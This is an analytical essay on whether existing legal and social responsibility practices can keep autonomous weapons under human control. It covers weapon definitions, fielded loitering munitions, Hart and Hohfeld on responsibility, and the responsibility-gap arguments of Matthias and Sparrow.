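# Can existing legal and social responsibility practices keep future autonomous weapons under human control?

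## Autonomous weapons and the argument from existing duties

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. A few such weapons have existed since at least the early 1990s. Since 2013, diplomats have discussed whether to ban or regulate them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. Over the same period, lawyers and philosophers have argued about who should be held responsible for the harm these weapons do.

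One argument is that people should be responsible for autonomous weapons, as they always have been for other weapons. Law and custom give duties to the people who build, buy and fire weapons, and those duties don't lapse because a machine does more of the work. Many critics accept this but worry that a society could settle exactly who is responsible for a weapon and still have nobody in control of it, especially as weapons become faster, more numerous and harder to predict.

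### What makes a weapon autonomous

The definition above follows the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that governs how American forces develop and use these weapons. The definition depends on what happens after activation, when the person who switched the weapon on may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when, or where. It doesn't mention artificial intelligence or what the weapon looks like. A drone whose pilot picks every target from a screen falls outside the definition, and some weapons that fall inside it contain no AI, as the Turkish broadcaster Anews points out in a November 2026 guide to the subject.

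Diplomats use a slightly different definition. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of the expert group that negotiates under the CCW, defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a person intervening. An earlier draft had only "select and engage", and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a newsletter that follows the talks, describes the word "identify" as one of the most disputed points of that week's session. If a weapon must do all three things to count, a government could argue that its own weapon doesn't count because a person had already identified the kind of thing it was to hit. The chair ruled out part of this argument in September 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, he told delegates that a system still counts if people give it a class of targets and it determines for itself which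 objects within the class to attack.

People can play three roles while such a weapon is working. In *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, a survey of the philosophical debate, Oimann (2023) uses the customary labels of a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop.

When a weapon has a human in the loop, a person approves each attack. The machine may find, track and rank possible targets and steer the munition, but it hits only what an operator has picked. The Pentagon calls such weapons semi-autonomous. It allows the operator to pick a "specific target group" as well as a single target, so one approval can cover several strikes. A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies as a group, but the set of all tanks of a certain model does not.

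A weapon with a human on the loop selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. When the human is out of the loop, nobody watches or can stop the weapon, and whoever launched it decided the area, the hours and the type of target beforehand. Both kinds of weapon are autonomous under the American directive, and American rules don't forbid the unsupervised kind. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complains that officials keep citing a requirement for a human in the loop that does not exist. The actual requirement is that a weapon's design allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase the United States has deliberately left vague.

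Some people reject the scheme because it defines the loop too narrowly. They argue that humans never leave the loop, since humans set the goals, write the rules of engagement and decide to deploy. Oimann quotes an American defence advisory board which held in 2012 that there are no fully autonomous systems, just as there are no fully autonomous sailors. The wider definition suits the question of who is responsible for a weapon, but the narrower one is needed to judge whether a person could have stopped a given strike.

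The labels also describe how people use a weapon, which may differ from what it can do. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in the online law and policy journal Just Security, gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. The drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. Yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on every attack. Similarly, the South Korean gun turret Super aEgis II can in theory fire automatically, but its maker told reporters that every customer wants a human to enter a password first. A change of orders could move such a weapon from one category to another without any change to its hardware.

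### Three weapons compared

The first example is the gun that a warship carries as its last defence against missiles. Its radar detects a fast object heading for the ship, a computer calculates the track, and the gun fires, all too quickly for a sailor to approve each burst. The crew turn the system on when they expect an attack, watch it, and can turn it off. The gun fits the American directive's category of operator-supervised weapons that protect crewed platforms against sudden or massed attack by engaging objects, not people. Weapons in this category do not need the special approval by senior officials that other autonomous weapons need. This exemption is understandable because incoming missiles look much alike, they come towards the ship, and few bystanders are nearby.

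A loitering munition is a flying bomb that circles over an area until it finds a target. Israel's Harpy could detect and destroy enemy radar transmitters by itself in the early 1990s. Its relative the Harop, which Azerbaijan reportedly used in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2016, searches a given area for targets that meet given criteria and attacks any it finds. The person who launches it chooses the area and the type of target, but the exact place and time of the strike depend on what its sensors detect. The term also covers weapons that leave much more to the operator. Human pilots flew earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 nearly all the way and handed over control only for the final dive.

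The third weapon is a group of machines that learn or coordinate while in use. It is mostly still in the future, though parts of it exist. Anduril already advertises software that lets several Altius drones hunt together under one operator. Such coordination can make an attack diverge from what the commander intended. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm against a particular formation of tanks that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, but by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The question is whether the swarm may now hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. The target no longer exists in the form the commander approved, and it is unclear whether he is responsible if the drones then break the laws of war.

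Machine learning adds a further difficulty. Engineers can read the rules of a conventionally programmed weapon, but a machine-learning system gets its behaviour from data. Oimann explains that if the system goes on learning after launch, its possible behaviour is no longer fixed when it leaves the factory. The philosopher Seumas Miller nevertheless argues that even self-learning weapons, though unpredictable, can be morally acceptable under some restricted conditions.

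Oimann lists four features that together explain the alarm about autonomous weapons: the machine takes over the decision to attack, people use it offensively, it is meant to kill human beings, and it relies on machine learning. Weapons with only one, two or three of these features have mostly caused little controversy in international discussions. The ship's gun has only the first feature, and a munition that hunts radars has the first two. A swarm that uses machine learning and is sent against infantry would have all four, and any claim about future weapons has to hold for that case.

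### What armed forces field in 2026

The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that countries are already developing and using weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. The clearest recent example is the V2U, a loitering munition that Russia deployed in February 2025 and that can reportedly find, choose and strike a target without an operator or a radio link. The political scientist Horowitz (2016) wrote in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* that lethal autonomous weapons "do not generally exist today", but that is now out of date.

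As far as outsiders can tell, weapons that leave the choice of target to a person and automate much of the rest are much more common than weapons that choose their own targets. bdnews24 (2026) mentions AI-assisted semi-autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan, Gaza, Iran and the Gulf. In Ukraine's raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final targets on their screens, and software kept each drone on course if it lost the signal. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, drones of all kinds account for an estimated 70 percent of Russian casualties. This figure shows how much these armies depend on unmanned weapons, but it does not measure autonomy, since human pilots fly many of them.

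The same article reports that the American defence secretary announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer on 30 September 2026. The command is still mostly at the planning stage. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that its planners were setting deadlines two months after the announcement.

Evidence about the human role in any particular attack is poor. What the public knows of the V2U comes largely from the intelligence service of Ukraine, which is a party to the war. The Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, may have hunted retreating soldiers in Libya in 2020. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that these drones had worked without a data connection to an operator, and some analysts concluded that they were fully autonomous, which the manufacturer disputes. Just Security interprets the American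 directive to mean that the United States does not currently authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons, and says it knows of no report to the contrary, but the Pentagon has not confirmed this outright. A wrecked drone may reveal what its software could do, but it is much harder to establish whether a person approved the attack. It seems safe to say that the capability is in the field, and that nobody outside the armed forces concerned can say how often they use it without human approval.

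### The argument in five steps

Suppose, then, that weapons of the third kind arrive in numbers. Why might someone expect people to keep control of them without any new rules? The most promising answer starts from responsibility practices, which are settled ways, legal or social, of giving people duties and calling them to account for how they carry them out. It runs like this:

1. To be responsible for what a weapon does is to hold a position defined by duties.
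2. Social and legal rules create such positions, whatever machine people use.
3. Existing rules already give these positions to the people who design, approve, order and use autonomous weapons.
4. Those people will have both the ability and the motive to keep the weapons within human limits.
5. Governments will keep the rules in force and enforce them.

Therefore existing practices can be relied on to keep future weapons under human control.

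This reconstruction combines claims that philosophers, soldiers and governments make in different places and for different purposes, so it would be unfair to attribute the whole argument to any one of them.

The argument's first step draws most on Johnson and Noorman's *Responsibility practices in robotic warfare* (2014), published in a U.S. Army journal, which says that responsibility is best conceived of as a set of practices. On this view, to call a commander responsible for a drone is to say what other people can expect her to see to beforehand and answer for afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) distinguishes a person's duties for the future from fault for what has already happened. The argument's first step relies on duties for the future. Some philosophers deny that these duties settle who is at fault, because they think a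 machine can do harm for which no person can fairly be blamed (a "responsibility gap").

If positions like the commander's come from rules among people, the machine's abilities cannot abolish them. Deborah Johnson argued in 2006 that computers stay tied to the intentions of those who design and use them, and would do nothing without human activity. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues similarly that artificial intelligence continues a long trend in war, from artillery through strategic bombing, of distancing those who use force from those who suffer it, and does not fundamentally alter the moral structure that governs force. *Responsibility practices and unmanned military technologies* (2013) treats responsibility for a robot as the outcome of ongoing negotiation between people. But such negotiation can go badly, because people who are free to assign duties regardless of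 the machine can also assign them vaguely, or to somebody with no power to carry them out.

Existing rules support the third step. Under the American directive, developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions and give it controls that trained operators can understand. Lawyers must review it, and anyone who authorises, directs or operates it must act with appropriate care and within the law of war. International humanitarian law, which governs how armed conflict is fought, likewise binds states and individuals and places no obligations on machines. Wood (2024), in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that in almost all cases some human will obviously be responsible for the decision to deploy a weapon and for everything that follows from it.

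The first three steps of the argument concern who is responsible, while the fourth and fifth are predictions about control. The two are easy to confuse because the duties are so often duties to keep control. For instance, the directive requires designers to build weapons that finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, and that otherwise break off or ask an operator for more input. This rule establishes the designers' duty, but finding out whether a given swarm actually breaks off requires testing it.

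The existence of a duty does not show that people will be motivated to meet it. A commander who expects to answer for dead civilians has a reason not to use an unpredictable weapon, and even one who cares nothing for civilians will not want it to attack his own troops. But he may also expect to lose the battle without it. Governments face the same conflict when they decide what to enforce. The directive allows the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. In 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the whole document within 90 days, so today's duties may have changed by the time future weapons arrive.

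People can therefore accept the first three steps without accepting the other two, and many do. *Box V* (2026), a statement by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a new treaty, welcomes draft language under which responsibility cannot be transferred to machines. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as a guardian of humanitarian law, endorses a draft that restates many existing duties. But in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it also asks for prohibitions that go beyond existing law. These include a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because the ICRC can hardly imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawful harm. Bode et al. (2023) want new law for a different reason. They argue that without it, whatever states do with these weapons will continue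 to set the level and quality of human control.

Russia and the United States come closest to making the full argument, since both oppose new binding rules because they say existing law is sufficient. This could mean that the law already covers every weapon and every user, which only repeats the third step, or that the law will keep the weapons under human control. Only the second reading reaches the conclusion, and it needs evidence about machines, soldiers and governments that can't be found by interpreting the rules.

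## How duties make people responsible

The first two steps of the argument are that being responsible for a weapon means holding a position defined by duties, and that social and legal rules create such positions regardless of what the machine can do. Whether these claims are true depends on what "responsible" means, and people use the word in several ways, often within one sentence.

### Hart's drunken captain

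In the 1960s the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated four senses of "responsible" with a story about a sea captain, which *Hart on Responsibility* retells. The captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew. He was drunk every night of his final trip and was responsible for losing the ship and everyone on it. People said he was insane, but the doctors considered him responsible for his actions. A court found him criminally responsible.

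The captain's responsibility for the passengers was role-responsibility, the duties that came with his post. He had it before he left port and would still have had it if the voyage had gone well. His responsibility for the loss of the ship was causal, and a storm or a missile can be responsible in the same sense. The doctors meant capacity, which *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) describes as having powers such as understanding, reasoning and self-control. The court meant liability, or whether the law could punish him.

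The argument's first step relies on role-responsibility, which is forward-looking. Cane, in *Role Responsibility*, argues that in public institutions role-responsibility rests on authority and power, not on physical or mental capacity. On that view, a defence minister is responsible for the army because she can give it orders, even if she has never fired a gun. Adams (2014), in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, points out that many roles carry responsibility for results as well as for effort. A ship's captain, for example, is responsible for getting the ship safely to its destination, not just for trying hard to do so.

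Anyone writing rules for autonomous weapons has to choose between two kinds of duty. The rules can require a commander to take reasonable care that a weapon hits no civilians, or to ensure that it hits none. Under the second kind, he fails in his duty whenever the weapon hits a civilian, however careful he was.

### Duties and the people who can claim them

"Role" is still a rather loose word for everything a post involves. Half a century before Hart, the American jurist Hohfeld (1913) supplied a more exact vocabulary in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*. He thought it more or less useless to define the basic legal relations, so he set them out in pairs instead. The list in *Hohfeld on Rights* matches each position with the one that another party must hold at the same time. Three of these pairs matter for weapons.

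When one person has a duty to another, the other has a claim (Hohfeld called it a right). If a contractor owes the army a working fuse, the army has a claim to one against the contractor. Someone with a power can change another person's legal position, and that other person is under a liability. When an officer gives an order, for example, a soldier acquires a new duty. This sense of "liability" is wider than Hart's, because the soldier is liable to receive orders without having done anything wrong. An immunity protects its holder from such changes, and whoever would otherwise make them is under a disability. All of these are normative positions, which describe where a person stands under a set of rules.

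Each party to these relations is a person, or a body such as a company or a state that the law treats as one. A machine can't be a party unless lawmakers decide to treat it as a person too. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* opens with a remark from the American admiral Hyman Rickover, who said in 1961 testimony on radiation safety that people may delegate responsibility but still have it. The limit on who can hold a duty helps to explain his remark. An officer can hand a task to a machine by switching it on. To hand over the duty as well, he would need a rule that gave him the power to do so and a recipient able to owe it.

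### One strike, five positions

Suppose an army launches a loitering munition to search ten square kilometres for half an hour and destroy any enemy air-defence radar it finds. The munition detects a signal, dives and hits a weather radar mounted on a truck, killing two civilian technicians. The positions below are typical, but the rules differ from country to country.

| Duty-holder | Before the strike | After the strike |
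|---|---|---|
| Designer | Duty to the army to build what the contract describes, including a search that stops at the set boundary and time | Duty to hand over design records if an inquiry has the power to demand them; liability to pay for a defect, unless the law gives contractors an immunity |
| Weapons reviewer | Duty to check that troops can use the weapon lawfully; power to withhold approval, if the army's rules make approval a condition of use | Duty to explain the approval; liability to discipline for a careless check |
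| Commander | Power to order the launch; duty to find out who else is in the area | Duty to report the deaths and have someone look into them; liability to punishment for a wrongful order |
| Operator | Liability to receive orders; duty to enter the area, time and type of target correctly | Duty to report what happened; liability to discipline for a wrong entry |
| State | Power to make the rules for the other four; duty to other states to keep its forces within the law of war | Duty to answer for and repair a breach; often an immunity from being sued in foreign courts |

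None of these entries depends on how the munition recognises a radar. If an army replaced it with an artillery shell, or with a swarm that learns, the rules could keep most of the table unchanged. This is why the first two steps are attractive. *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* makes the same point by imagining a military robot that appears out of nowhere and joins a battle. It might then be unclear whether any human was responsible. But engineers and officers put real robots into battle, so the question is which of these people bears the most responsibility.

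The table also shows that even when several parties have duties concerning a weapon, the people it kills, or their relatives, may have no claim that they can enforce themselves. The designer owes his duty to the army, which paid for the weapon, so the technicians' families can't rely on it. The state owes its main duty to other states.

It also does not follow that anyone was at fault. Several things caused the two deaths, including the launch order, the sensor's settings and the reviewer's approval, and everyone involved was sane and competent. But if the truck was on no map and its signal looked just like a military one, everyone may have followed the rules. Several people would still have had role-responsibility, but it would be hard to find anyone to blame.

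### Why Johnson thinks a gap would be a choice

Some philosophers expect cases like that to become more common. Andreas Matthias and Robert Sparrow argue that once machines learn from experience and nobody can control or predict them, no human can fairly be held responsible for what they do. In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, Johnson (2014) replies that this prediction depends on two mistakes, one about how technology develops and one about responsibility. She does not argue that such machines will never exist.

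Johnson draws on research in science and technology studies, which suggests that funders, regulators, manufacturers, journalists and the public all push a new technology in different directions, and that its design settles when enough of them agree. Even what is technically feasible depends on researchers continuing to work on it and on somebody continuing to pay them. It is therefore a mistake to imagine that each technical advance leads to the next by a logic of its own, until engineers arrive at machines that nobody understands.

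Her military example was a 2012 Pentagon report, which suggested that future robots would be built less to act independently and more to support human decisions. That suggestion now looks wrong, since by 2026 Russia had the V2U in the field and the Pentagon had announced a command for autonomous warfare. These developments don't refute her, because she accepted that more autonomous machines might well come, and that a responsibility gap might come with them, but argued that human choices would be the cause. She also worried that talk of an inevitable gap could help create one, by making people comfortable with it and distracting them from designing machines for which humans can answer.

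For nobody to be responsible for a machine, people must make two decisions. They must put into use something they can neither understand nor control, and they must accept that nobody answers for it. It is a mistake to treat these as one decision, because people can make the first and refuse the second. The law already does this in some areas through strict liability, which can make a company pay for harm it could not have prevented.

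Johnson thinks people want accountability after an accident. She uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify what he did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A complicated machine involves many actors, and each is accountable for a part. Investigators can ask whether the design was adequate, whether the parts met their specifications, whether the instructions were clear and whether the users followed them.

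*Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on civilian harm caused by teams of soldiers and AI, takes a similar view. It cites a declaration on responsible AI that treats responsibility as a relation rather than a property of an agent. It recommends asking to whom someone is responsible, and how this shows in the way decisions are made.

Bovens's definition fits Hohfeld's scheme well when the forum is a court, but less well when it is the public. A court has the power to question the commander who ordered the strike on the truck, and he has a duty to explain himself and is liable to a sentence. Newspaper readers can expect an explanation, and an army may feel obliged to give one, but the readers can't compel it. Social rules create responsibilities, as described in the second step, but when a weapon's performance is secret, there is a large difference between expecting an answer and being able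 to demand one.

Johnson concludes that the nature of a technology is relevant to who answers for it but doesn't settle the matter. People in the future might hold manufacturers accountable, divide accountability among several parties, expect robots to explain themselves, or accept that no human is responsible. She thinks there are good reasons to keep holding humans responsible, chiefly that it keeps pressure on developers to make their machines safe.

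This is a good argument against inevitability, but the word "choice" makes it sound more reassuring than it is. On Johnson's own account, a technology results from the decisions of many people, none of whom decides the whole. A responsibility gap could arise in the same way. A laboratory might pick a learning algorithm because it is accurate, a procurement office might drop a data recorder to save weight, and a ministry might classify the accident reports. Each decision might be reasonable by itself, but together they would create a weapon for which nobody can be held responsible, even though no one chose that outcome.

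### What happened when drones arrived

If people settle responsibility among themselves, we should be able to see them do it when a new weapon comes into service. Merel Noorman's *Responsibility practices and unmanned military technologies* explores how the introduction of unmanned aircraft into the American armed forces led people to renegotiate who was responsible for what. While they negotiated what the aircraft should do and mean, they also negotiated how to interpret and assign responsibility.

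Johnson and Noorman's *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (2014) draws on this case and lists some of the results. The armed forces wrote new procedures and protocols, pilots had to learn new skills, commanders had to develop new strategies, and decision-making changed considerably. These changes were slow. Engineers had been developing unmanned aircraft for over fifty years, but the debate about responsibility gained momentum only once armed forces were using drones on a larger scale. The United States was still working out its norms, policies and laws for drones in 2014.

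Armed forces had to decide who should fly drones. Pagan, Astwood and Phillips (2014), in *Operator Qualification Differences between Manned and Unmanned Aerial System (UAS)*, reported that operators of the Predator drone had to be qualified aviators, whose training took years and cost $1 million per pilot. The Shadow drone programme used junior and middle-ranking enlisted personnel with no flying experience. The Navy had no empirically validated standard for selecting operators.

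The Predator's larger size and ability to carry missiles explain part of the difference, but they can hardly explain all of it. A service that chooses between an officer who is a qualified pilot and an enlisted soldier is also choosing the rank, training and professional culture of the person who will hold the operator's duties. This supports Noorman's view that responsibility comes from people's arrangements rather than from the hardware.

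"Negotiation" is perhaps too friendly a word for this process. A soldier whose superiors assign him to the Shadow doesn't bargain over his duties. Johnson herself says that certain actors win negotiations over technology by getting others to adopt their way of thinking. The people living under the drones usually have no say in them.

The Predator's history is also limited as evidence about autonomous weapons, because human crews flew the aircraft remotely. It's reasonable to guess that the armed forces could divide up responsibility for a machine that nobody is flying, as they did for the Predator, but its history doesn't show that they could.

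### What Johnson and Noorman ask for

Their recommendations start from the principle that human beings are responsible for the behaviour of artificial agents. "Artificial agents" is their term for robots and software that carry out tasks on people's behalf without constant supervision. They want people to recognise this principle explicitly and publicly, and they follow it with four pieces of advice, which they revised after trying out a draft on a small group of experts.

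The first recommendation is to think of an artificial agent as a system that includes its human parts. A loitering munition, for example, is useless without the people who maintain it, train its operators and decide where it may fly. The second is for developers to address questions of responsibility early. The third is for anybody who calls a machine autonomous to say exactly what it can do by itself. People call some drones autonomous because they can take off from an aircraft carrier and land on it unaided, which is very different from choosing targets in combat.

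The last piece of advice is to think in terms of responsibility practices. Engineers learn what others expect of them from manuals, codes of ethics and colleagues. Those who fall short may be spoken to privately or get a bad annual evaluation, and after a disaster like the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the public may demand an explanation from the whole profession. Soldiers learn to follow orders from both military law and the culture of their unit. Johnson and Noorman apply the same idea to robots in war, where it may at first seem that nobody should be held responsible for what an autonomous machine does.

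*Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* does not claim that the practices of 2014 were good enough. It says that even if engineers design a machine to encourage responsible use, "social practices still must be developed" to go with it. If people release agents for which no human can fairly answer, they will have decided both to trust particular learning algorithms and to do without practices that assign responsibility. Johnson ends her own paper with a similar warning that people could come to accept robots knowing that no human understands how the machines reach their decisions. These points support the first two steps of the argument, but not the conclusion that existing practices can be relied on.

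Johnson went further in an article for a general audience, *Don't Fear the Robots! Human Responsibility Will Keep Them in Check*, published in the American magazine Reason. Near the beginning, she writes that, judging from experience, existing liability rules, insurance schemes and public criticism "will make sure that humans take responsibility" for the robots they build. This is a prediction about who will answer for the robots, which is a weaker claim than the one in the headline, that they will be kept in check. Editors often write headlines, so the stronger claim may not be hers.

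She weakens her claim over the course of the article. Partway through, she writes that if someone deployed a system that behaved in unpredictable and dangerous ways, we "would (or should)" hold that person responsible. The words "or should" matter a great deal because they allow the sentence to be read as only a demand, not a prediction. By the end, she says that future generations may decide that no human is responsible, and that practices that hold humans responsible "can be developed".

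Her evidence about weapons in particular is thin, consisting mostly of public concern about drones and warfare at a distance. Still, the optimistic version of the argument reached the press. In March 2015 Fortune's *Forget the naysayers robots pose no threat to humanity these experts say* (2015) ran a passage, which also appears in Reason, about a drone that picks out enemy combatants and fires on them. The argument concerned who should answer for such a drone, but it appeared under a headline saying that robots pose no threat.

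### When a practice names the wrong person

Rules can make almost anybody liable. In England a court can convict parents because their child doesn't go to school. We can still ask whether this is fair to a mother who tried everything, because being responsible is different from being held responsible under the rules. Some philosophers have proposed that a sufficiently senior person could sign a "blank check" and accept responsibility in advance for whatever military robots do. If a general signed one, we would know whom to hold responsible for the strike on the weather truck, but it is much less clear that the general would have done anything wrong.

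Responsibility practices can also place the burden on the people with the least power. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* describes computer simulations that defence consultants use to try out tactics. The results indirectly influence doctrine and what the armed forces buy. The simulations include no civilians, so nobody using them can learn which weapons would spare civilians. The consultants take essentially no responsibility for this, because their contribution is too indirect for ordinary ideas of personal blame. But a new lieutenant in his first battle, using equipment that the simulations helped to select, feels fully accountable. This anecdote comes from one person who has taught military ethics to officers and midshipmen, and it can't show how common such simulations are. It is plausible, though, because a lieutenant who gave an order is much easier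 to identify than a consultant who left something out years before.

In other cases a practice doesn't assign responsibility to anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises work from the 1990s in which Helen Nissenbaum argued that accountability was eroding as computers spread. So many people contributed to a system that each could blame the others. People accepted bugs as inevitable and blamed the computer, and software companies claimed ownership of their products while disclaiming any liability for how they performed. These habits were as settled as any code of ethics, so a responsibility practice can also be a way of avoiding responsibility.

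Defenders of the practice view can reply that it doesn't claim that every practice is good. People who object to the treatment of the lieutenant usually appeal to norms that armies and courts already accept, such as the norm that those with authority should answer for how they use it. Cane's account of role-responsibility supports this reply. If this responsibility rests on authority and power, then whoever commissions the simulation has the duty to put civilians into it, and the ministry can write that into the contract. Adams would add that it isn't always a mistake to name someone as responsible who did nothing wrong. The captain is responsible for the ship's safe arrival even if he has made no error, and anyone who takes the post can know this beforehand.

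That reply seems sufficient for duties, since people can reassign a duty they find in the wrong place. It is less convincing about blame. Even if everyone in an army, including the lieutenant, agreed that the lieutenant was to blame for what the simulation left out, they would be wrong. So the first step needs qualifying, because rules can determine who must take care beforehand and who must explain, apologise or pay afterwards, but they can't by themselves make a person guilty.

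### When the design comes first

*Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* itself raises the other objection, that engineers' early decisions can rule out some ways of assigning responsibility later. Its example is Google's driverless car. A debate about liability law in California and Nevada started quickly once the company began testing on public roads, but by then the engineers had already made many decisions about how the car should behave.

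The same problem is worse with weapons. If the designers of the loitering munition leave out a radio link, perhaps because an enemy could jam it, the army can still require the operator to watch the final dive and call it off if necessary, but he won't be able to. If the munition sends back no record of what its sensors detected, investigators can question the commander but may never learn why the munition classified a weather radar as a target, because the explosion that destroyed the truck also destroyed the evidence.

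The second step is that rules create positions regardless of which machine people use. This is true of rules, since a legislator can give anyone any duty. But a machine's design limits which duties a person can perform, and a duty doesn't protect anyone if it can't be performed.

The obvious remedy is to assign the duties sooner. Johnson and Noorman suggest that designers build in monitoring systems so that investigators can reconstruct an accident and decide who is accountable. They also mention interfaces that make it easier for operators to act responsibly. *Establishing human responsibility and accountability at early stages of the lifecycle* argues for assigning duties early in defence systems specifically. It builds on a 2024 framework from a research group at the standards body of the IEEE, an engineers' association. The framework divides a system's life into stages and examines the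 human decisions in each, starting with the earliest.

This would work only if the people at each stage understood one another, and *Establishing human responsibility and accountability at early stages of the lifecycle* reports significant gaps in understanding between them. Lawyers and political experts may follow the international debate without knowing how the technology works or which standards guide engineers. Engineers know the technology but are less familiar with the law of war and how troops will use the finished system. General guidance on responsible AI could help, but it typically excludes military systems.

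Another reply applies even after the design is finished. Whatever the engineers left out, someone can still have a duty not to buy the weapon, and someone else a duty not to launch it where civilians may be present. No design can remove these duties, so the second step still holds in a weaker form: there will always be some duty that a person can perform, though it may be a crude one. For example, a commander under attack whose only available munition has no radio link can decide whether to launch it, but can't control it after launch.

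## Whether people can fairly be blamed for what they could not foresee

Rules can require a commander to take care before he launches a weapon and to explain himself afterwards, but they don't settle whether he deserves blame if the weapon does something nobody expected. Blame is often easy to assign, for example when an engineer programs a weapon to attack civilians or an operator directs one at them. In what Oimann calls the hard cases, a weapon causes harm without anyone intending it or being careless. Philosophers have argued for two decades about whether such cases leave a responsibility gap and, if so, whether it matters.

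### Machines that learn

Matthias introduced the term in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He began with ordinary machines, for which either the manufacturer or the operator is responsible. We hold the operator responsible for what he does with a machine that behaves as its manual describes. But if the machine explodes or its brakes fail, we hold the manufacturer responsible instead, because the operator didn't have enough control over it.

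Machines that learn do not fit this arrangement, because neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict their behaviour, even in principle. Matthias concluded that neither can be morally responsible or legally liable for it. *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (Oimann and Tollon, 2025) quotes him as saying that a responsibility gap arises where "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to assume responsibility for them. Society could avoid the gap by giving up such machines, but he thought this unrealistic.

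His argument rests on only two claims, that people can't predict what the machine will do and that it is unjust to hold them responsible for what they can't control. Neither claim requires the machine to have anything like a mind.

### Programmer, commander and machine

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the idea to war. The U.S. Army was then planning a "robot army" for 2012, and he asked who should be responsible if an autonomous weapon took part in an atrocity that we would normally call a war crime. His argument runs roughly like this:

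1. To fight a war justly, it must be possible to hold someone justly responsible for the deaths that occur in it.
2. It is unjust to hold people responsible for what they could not control.
3. Once an autonomous weapon chooses its own targets, neither its programmer nor its commander controls what it attacks.
4. The weapon can't be responsible either, because nobody can punish it.
5. So we can't justly hold anyone responsible for the deaths it causes, and it is wrong to use it in war.

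The programmer escapes blame because he could not have predicted the weapon's choices. That unpredictability needn't be a flaw in his work, since the army asked for a weapon that makes its own choices. The commander ordered the attack, but the weapon picked the target. We could still blame the commander, but *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017) quotes Sparrow's warning that officers would then sometimes be "entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control".

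The remaining candidate for blame is the weapon itself. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls the whole argument the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection, after this step. As Oimann and Tollon explain it, Sparrow's machine is competent enough that the people around it are excused, but not enough to be blamed itself.

Some philosophers reject the fourth premise. Daniel Tigard, for example, suggests that we could sanction a machine by restricting what it may do or rewriting its code. Oimann answers that this treats the machine as a moral agent, although its hardware and original programming still limit what it can decide. Rewriting the code may well make the weapon safer, but this seems no different from repairing it.

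Others dispute the third premise, saying that an autonomous weapon is a tool like any other and that its decisions are merely delayed human decisions. The lawyer Marco Sassòli holds that weapons and soldiers differ in kind, since weapons are objects and soldiers are subjects. He may be right, but that doesn't settle who is to blame. We excuse a gunner whose shell explodes in the barrel if he had every reason to trust it, even though the shell is also a tool.

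The argument depends on its second premise, the control requirement. Without it, we could blame the commander who gave the order even if he could not have known what would happen. The requirement is also hard to give up. If a bus driver with no history of illness has a stroke at the wheel, we would not blame him for the crash. Knowledge matters as well as physical control, because a person who can't foresee a harm has no reason to prevent it.

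But "what they could not control" could mean either a particular strike or the risk that some strike will go wrong. A commander may be unable to control which vehicle a weapon hits but still be able to decide not to use the weapon.

### Five wrong attacks in 5,000

Suppose an army tests a loitering munition and finds that it hits the wrong thing once in every 1,000 attacks, although it is far from certain that tests could establish such a figure. The army then uses it 5,000 times against enemy trucks. Each commander checks the area, follows the manual and has no special reason to expect a mistake. We should still expect about five attacks to hit something like a bus full of civilians. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 5,000 attacks go right is 0.999^5,000, or about 0.7 percent.

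A commander who launches one munition runs a 0.1 percent risk that it will go wrong, and he can't know that his will be the one that does. But the officials who approve the munition for 5,000 attacks can be almost certain that some will go wrong. They can foresee roughly how many buses it will hit, though not which ones. They also have some control over that number, because they could refuse to buy the munition or insist on one that goes wrong only once in 10,000 attacks.

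So even if there is a responsibility gap among the commanders, it isn't obvious that there is one among the officials. The replies to Matthias and Sparrow differ mainly about these two groups, and about whether anybody has to be blamed for the five buses.

### Paying without being at fault

One reply is that people already accept liability without control, as when strict liability makes a careful company pay. Several writers would use compensation law or state responsibility to deal with autonomous weapons, and Oimann lists Santoro and colleagues (2008) among them. The families of the bus passengers could then get money from the army or the manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless.

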